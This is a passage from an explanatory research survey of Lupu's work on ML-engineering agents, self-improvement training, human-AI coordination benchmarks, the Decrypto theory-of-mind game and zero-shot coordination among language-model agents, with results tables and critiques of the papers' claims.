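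The software the agent runs in made an even bigger difference. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview in their own environment, its medal rate was 45.9%, compared with a published 35.2%. This gain was larger than the one in the paper's abstract, and it involved no new search method or operators. A later version of the environment raised their best agents' medal rate to 55%.

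They also found that agents were poor at choosing which attempt to submit. An agent picks the attempt with the best score on its own validation data, but choosing by the true test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. They interpreted this as overfitting, meaning the agents' solutions were too closely tailored to the validation data.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, March 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team without Lupu, disputes that interpretation. It fixed the data splits, hid the evaluation labels from the agent and scored every attempt the same way. It concludes that noisy evaluation had caused most of the apparent overfitting, and argues that the same noise makes the 2025 result on search methods less clear. Still, *FML-bench* (2026) reports a similar result on 18 other research tasks, where a simple greedy agent nearly matched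 the best tree-search agent. Greedy search tended to work well where there were many ways to improve a solution, and broader search where there were few.

MLE-bench was still widely used in the second half of 2026, and *ScienceFlow*, a paper from that August, calls it the de facto standard for such agents. Scores have risen since Lupu's team reported theirs. On a different subset of 30 contests, the agent from Hambardzumyan and colleagues reached an average percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours, meaning it placed above roughly four-fifths of the entries on the original leaderboards. The strongest earlier agent had reached 72.7. The new agent used eight GPUs and Google's Gemini 3 models, so its result isn't comparable with the 47.7% medal rate.

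The speedrunning results are from models released by early 2025, several generations behind those of December 2026, so they are a historical baseline and do not show what current agents can do. Repeating the same 19 tasks today would also be less informative, because the winning programs are public and may be in the newer models' training data.

### Training problems that grow with the model

In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) tried to make the language model inside such agents better at revising its own work. The project was much smaller, and the paper lists Lupu's Meta affiliation as Meta Superintelligence Labs rather than FAIR.

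The ExIt method trains a model on one revision of an answer at a time. It stores the model's earlier attempts and uses them as new starting points, so a revised answer can become the next training problem. Long chains of revisions build up without the model having to complete one in a single training episode. The more obvious approach, having the model revise an answer many times in a row during training, is slow and requires a fixed limit on the number of revisions.

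ExIt favours starting points from which the model's results vary most. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and each try either succeeds or fails. If the success rate is $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when all eight tries have the same outcome and highest when four succeed. ExIt therefore drops problems that are too easy or still too hard, and brings in harder ones as the model improves.

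Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, which would also make the new problems alike. To prevent this, ExIt sometimes prompts the model for a revision that differs substantially from the previous answer. It also gives more weight to successful answers that are unlike the others in their group. TrajeDi had used a diversity bonus for a similar reason, but it compared sequences of actions, whereas ExIt compares finished answers.

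In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on three MLE-bench contests and tested it on three others. After 16 revisions it reached a normalised score of 58.6%, against 48.0% with standard reinforcement learning and 4.2% before training. These scores are not medal rates, and the test covered only three contests.

ExIt was designed to make the model better at revising its answers, but on these programming contests it improved the first answers instead. Between the first and last attempts, the ExIt model gained 8.4 points and the model with standard training gained 9.1. The mathematics results support the original aim more clearly. Revision added 2.0 points with ExIt and 1.1 with standard training, though the final scores were only 20.4% and 18.7%.

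The January 2026 paper *DéjàQ*, for which dblp lists Lupu as third of six authors, continues this line of work. Its subtitle describes the goal as the "open-ended evolution of diverse, learnable and verifiable problems". ExIt also selects for diversity and learnability. Verifiability matters because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to check the model's answers.

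## Coordination with people and theory of mind in language models

Lucas and Allen had objected that researchers measure cross-play only with partners from the same algorithm. In 2025 Lupu co-wrote two papers on better tests. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) examined why separately trained agents fail together in Overcooked, the cooking game used to test MAZE and PopGen. It attributed the failures mainly to poor state coverage, meaning that the agents had never practised many of the situations a new partner creates.

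That is a gap in experience rather than a clash of conventions like the one between the two drivers. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, although the JaxMARL paper had recommended it for that purpose. Given their finding, some of the improvement in the MAZE and PopGen results may come from wider practice alone, because varied partners lead an agent into more situations.

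OvercookedV2 adds chance events and gives the cooks different information, so one may know something the other needs. Even agents that have practised every situation don't coordinate well in it. Some of the new tasks require agents to adapt as they play, because partners must work out a way of communicating during the game.

The other paper, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), returns to Hanabi to test how well agents coordinate with people. Tests with human players are expensive and hard to reproduce, so Dizdarević and colleagues trained stand-ins on a large collection of human games, which other researchers can use to test their agents in two- and three-player Hanabi. They released only 3,079 of the human games, to encourage methods that need little human data. They host the stand-ins themselves instead of publishing them, which makes it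 harder to train an agent specifically for the test.

A high score is informative only to the extent that the stand-ins play like people, and they probably do this least well in situations that rarely came up in the human games.

*CURATe* (2024), by Alberts, Ellis, Lupu and Foerster, tests whether chat assistants remember a user's safety-critical needs later in a conversation. The ten models tested did significantly worse when the user also mentioned another person with conflicting preferences. Mentioning three other people's unrelated preferences had a much smaller effect.

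### How Decrypto works

Decrypto, the paper Lupu led on language models, tests coordination and theory of mind, the ability to reason about what another agent knows, believes or intends. In most earlier tests, a model reads a story and answers a question about it. For example, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the model predicts where the owner will look. The model never has to act on its answer, and it may fail only because it loses track of the object. Lupu and colleagues wanted models to interact while needing few other skills, so they adapted a board game based on word associations.

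Alice and Bob play against Eve, an eavesdropper. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same throughout the game. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits and gives a public hint for each digit. Bob and Eve guess the code independently, and then everyone sees the answer. Eve wins if she guesses two codes correctly or Bob guesses two wrong. Alice and Bob win if neither happens within eight turns.

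Suppose the keywords are *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*, and the code is 2-3-4. Alice gives the hints "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob knows the keywords and matches the hints to jazz, thunder and plane. On the first turn Eve can only pick one of the 24 possible codes at random. Once the code is public, she knows that "Zeus" goes with word 3. If Alice later uses "lightning" for the same word, Eve will probably guess that it also goes with word 3.

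So Alice needs less obvious hints as the game goes on, and which ones will work depends on her partner. For the same keywords and the code 4-1-3, Lupu and colleagues suggest "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". A geometric plane has two dimensions, and AC/DC recorded "Thunderstruck". "Clone" points to *star* for a partner who programs, because GitHub users can clone or star a project, or for one who thinks of the clone troopers in *Star Wars*.

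Bob can also learn something from the hints Alice avoided. Lupu and colleagues show this with a model from linguistics in which Alice tries to be clear to Bob but not to Eve. After hearing hints $u$, Bob should give each possible code $m$ a probability proportional to

$$P_{\text{Lit}}(m|u)^{\lambda\beta}\,\big(1-P_{\text{Eve}}(m|u)\big)^{\lambda\varepsilon}$$

$P_{\text{Lit}}$ is the probability of the code if one takes the hints at face value, and $P_{\text{Eve}}$ is the chance that Eve guesses it. The weights $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ reflect how much a miscommunication or an interception would matter on that turn, and $\lambda$ is how reliably Alice chooses good hints.

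In another game with the same keywords, Alice has already used "bass" for *jazz*. She now gives "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". "Fusion" could refer to stars or to jazz, so 1-3-4 and 2-3-4 are equally likely based on the hint alone. But Eve has seen "bass" and will probably think of music. Suppose she would guess 2-3-4 with probability 0.8 and 1-3-4 with probability 0.2. If $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ are all 1, the jazz reading gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ and the star reading gets $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

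Bob should therefore favour *star* by four to one, because a careful Alice would have avoided such an easy hint for *jazz*. To see that, he has to consider what Alice believes about Eve's beliefs. If it is the last turn and Eve has intercepted nothing, one interception can't lose the game, so $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the two readings are tied again.

Two simple programs show how much the game depends on shared word associations. One measures word similarity with GloVe and the other with Word2Vec, both standard methods. As Alice, each program picks a hint from the $K$ words most similar to the keyword, and as Bob it matches each hint to the most similar keyword. Two copies of the same program never miscommunicate, but when the two different programs play together with $K$ above 128, most games end in miscommunication. With GloVe, for example, "oil" is the 50th most similar word to "fire", but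 with Word2Vec it isn't in the top thousand.

At $K = 16$, the programs coordinated better with each other than any of the language models tested did, but they coordinated poorly with language models. The language models did no worse with one another than with copies of themselves.

### Decrypto with human players

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. They then replayed the games with other players in Bob's seat, keeping the human hints and Eve's guesses unchanged. Bob can miss at most two codes per game, or 20 in total.

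| Player in Bob's seat | Games won | Codes missed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% | 11 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 16.7% | 12.7 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 18.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 17.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 3.3% | 18.7 | 4.7 |
| GloVe program | 0% | 20 | 3.1 |

The human players won four of ten games, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%. Claude played the same ten games three times and won five of the 30 (16.7%), which falls within that range. The number of missed codes is more informative because every player had the same hints. By that measure, Claude came close to the human players and the other models were far behind.

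The replays also put the models at a disadvantage. A human Alice chose each hint after seeing how her human partner had guessed so far. If a model misread a hint, she couldn't adjust the next one. The results therefore measure how well models understand hints meant for someone else, and models might do better in a live game. Lupu and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and doesn't represent human ability in general.

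Models were more successful as eavesdroppers. When DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 replaced Llama as Eve in the replays, the human teams won only 20% of games, according to the paper's results table. This conflicts with the paper's text, which gives a human win rate of 33% against the strongest eavesdroppers.

### Smarties and perspective-taking

Lupu and colleagues also used the game to adapt two experiments from child psychology. In the Smarties task, a child opens a sweet box and finds pencils. The experimenter asks what the child had thought was inside and what another child would think. Young children often answer "pencils" to both.

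In the Decrypto version, Eve answers three separate prompts:

1. Guess the four keywords from the hints so far.
2. After seeing the real keywords, state what she had thought they were.
3. After seeing the real keywords, predict what a second eavesdropper who hasn't seen them would think.

Scoring counts only turns on which the first guess was wrong. To pass the weak version, the model must not give the real keywords in answer to the second or third prompt, and most models did well on this. To pass the strong version, it must give the same answer as it gave to the first prompt, and no model scored above 10%.

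That low score is weaker evidence about theory of mind than it first appears. A child can remember expecting sweets, but the model answers each prompt independently and has to reconstruct its guess. Many sets of four words could fit the hints, so a model might understand that it had been mistaken and still name a different set from the one it first guessed. In the third prompt, a second eavesdropper could also reasonably make a different guess. Lupu and colleagues describe the result as poor self-consistency.

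In the more revealing perspective-taking test, the model playing Alice gives her hints and then predicts what Eve will guess. Eve succeeded about 52% of the time, but every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted an interception on nearly every turn, even the first, when Eve can only guess at random, and even when the prompt stressed that Eve didn't know the keywords. If Alice expected an interception, she should also have chosen different hints.

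### Whether newer models were worse

The paper reports that reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1, were significantly worse at some of these tasks than the older Llama 3.1-70B. Llama was only slightly ahead on the weak Smarties tests, and in perspective-taking it was less accurate than the other models at predicting Eve's guess.

However, the accuracy figures don't refute Lupu and colleagues. A model that always predicts the correct code will be right whenever Eve intercepts, about 52% of the time, without considering what she knows. Llama's predicted interception rate could also be lower because it made more mistakes, but its written reasoning did include the observation that Eve had no information to work from in the first turn.

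The broader claim about newer models rests on a comparison with a single older model, Llama. Llama also comes from a different company than the models it beat, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning training from other differences. In the replayed human games, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the best players. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that several strong models of early 2025 failed to exclude their own information when predicting an opponent.

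The ICML 2026 version of the paper makes some claims more cautiously. In an earlier abstract for ICLR, Lupu and colleagues had called Decrypto the first platform for designing interactive theory-of-mind experiments. In the ICML abstract, they call it the first that "isolates" such evaluation in an interactive setting, and they limit the claim that models fall short of humans and simple programs to "key game metrics". They still claim that reasoning models are significantly worse than older ones, but they don't name any models in the abstract. A summary for general readers compares the models' weaknesses to those of children under five, which goes further than the Smarties results justify.

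### Later tests of theory of mind

Claude 3.7 and o1 were old models by late 2026, and their successors have done better on other tests. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues tested six models and a group of people on 600 tasks. Players had to get a character to hold a target belief by moving objects or sending characters into rooms, without using conversation to persuade anyone. GPT-5 solved about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human group, though its performance varied more with context. Both people and models did better at creating true beliefs than false ones.

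This is good evidence against a general decline in theory of mind, but the test is very different from Decrypto. It depends on tracking people and objects, which Lupu and colleagues deliberately left out of Decrypto, and a character's beliefs follow from what that character has seen. In Decrypto, Alice has to judge what an opponent will infer from an ambiguous hint.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reran a 2023 test on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The test's strictest measure requires a model to answer every belief question about a scenario correctly. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. The newer models did much better but were still behind people.

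Getting better at answering questions about beliefs may not make a model a better partner. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, argues that most tests measure only whether a model can predict others, and don't directly test whether it adapts to a new partner. This fits a small result in the Decrypto paper, where a version of Llama 3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on theory-of-mind data did slightly worse in the human replays than the ordinary model.

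### Coordination among language-model agents

Lupu returned to the problem of unfamiliar partners in November 2026, as third of seven authors on a paper about language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested the models in nine small cooperative games. The paper lists all seven authors at BOLD, the Oxford lab that Foerster directs, so Lupu was apparently still connected with Oxford then. It also refers to his Quebec scholarship in the past tense.

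The game they analyse most closely is Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall and has to help Bob guess which it is. She can switch a light on or leave it off for a reward of 0, remove the wall for a reward of −5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then either guesses, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess for a reward of 0.5. The two share all rewards.

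Partners who have agreed that "on" means cat can earn 10 every time. Strangers cannot know whether "on" means cat or dog, and a random guess earns 0 on average. Their best option is to remove the wall, which guarantees them $-5 + 10 = 5$.

The prompts explained that agents would meet independently developed partners, but many agents still used the light. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, found no real reason to prefer either meaning but chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on" to naturally mean dog. Some models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of trials, down from about 75%, and turned the light on in all the others.

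These results are a more direct test of the Decrypto claim about newer models because they include comparisons within model families. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in 6% to 11% of trials, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Qwen3-Max-Thinking also did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-14B, which nearly always made the safe choice.

More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often assumed a convention that its partner didn't share. Claude Opus 5 improved, removing the wall in none of its trials at low effort and 74% at high effort. Newer models are therefore not always worse at coordinating with strangers, but greater general ability doesn't reliably make them better at it.

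Hayler and colleagues attribute the failures partly to weak theory of mind and partly to models not recognising that no convention exists, but say their experiments can't separate the two. The second problem may help explain how GPT-5 could beat people at arranging beliefs while related models failed at Cat & Dog. The right answer in the belief tasks depends on what a character has seen, but a player in Cat & Dog can't work out what the light means just by reasoning about a stranger.

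Their remedy is to add a short warning against arbitrary conventions to each agent's prompt. As in Other-Play, developers agree in advance on a general principle but not on how to play any particular game. With the warning, all 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in Cat & Dog, although each pairing played only five games.

The same text makes agents too cautious when they have time to develop a convention. In a ten-round version of the game, GPT-5.2 playing with itself averaged 82.7 without the text, but with the text it made the safe choice every round and scored 50.

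They also tried an enlarged version of the matrix game from Lupu's TrajeDi work, but left it out of their main results. They argue that success in this game depends on players picking the same arbitrary convention, the opposite of what zero-shot coordination is meant to achieve. The criticism applies less to the original 2021 game, because the enlarged version's extra row and column give the diagonal a midpoint that players might also choose.

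Language models did have some advantages over standard reinforcement learning. They solved a game from *Self-Explaining Deviations* in which one player makes a risky jump to signal to the other that there is a trampoline, while players trained with two widely used methods usually did nothing. In a game of matching cards by their features, models that chose their moves one at a time did about as well as people.

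In full Hanabi, language models still scored well below experienced human players. Hayler and colleagues cite another team's 2026 study in which the best language-model agents averaged about 15 points, even with a lenient scoring rule and software that helped them make deductions. Experienced human players score above 20, and the best agents trained for zero-shot coordination score above 24.
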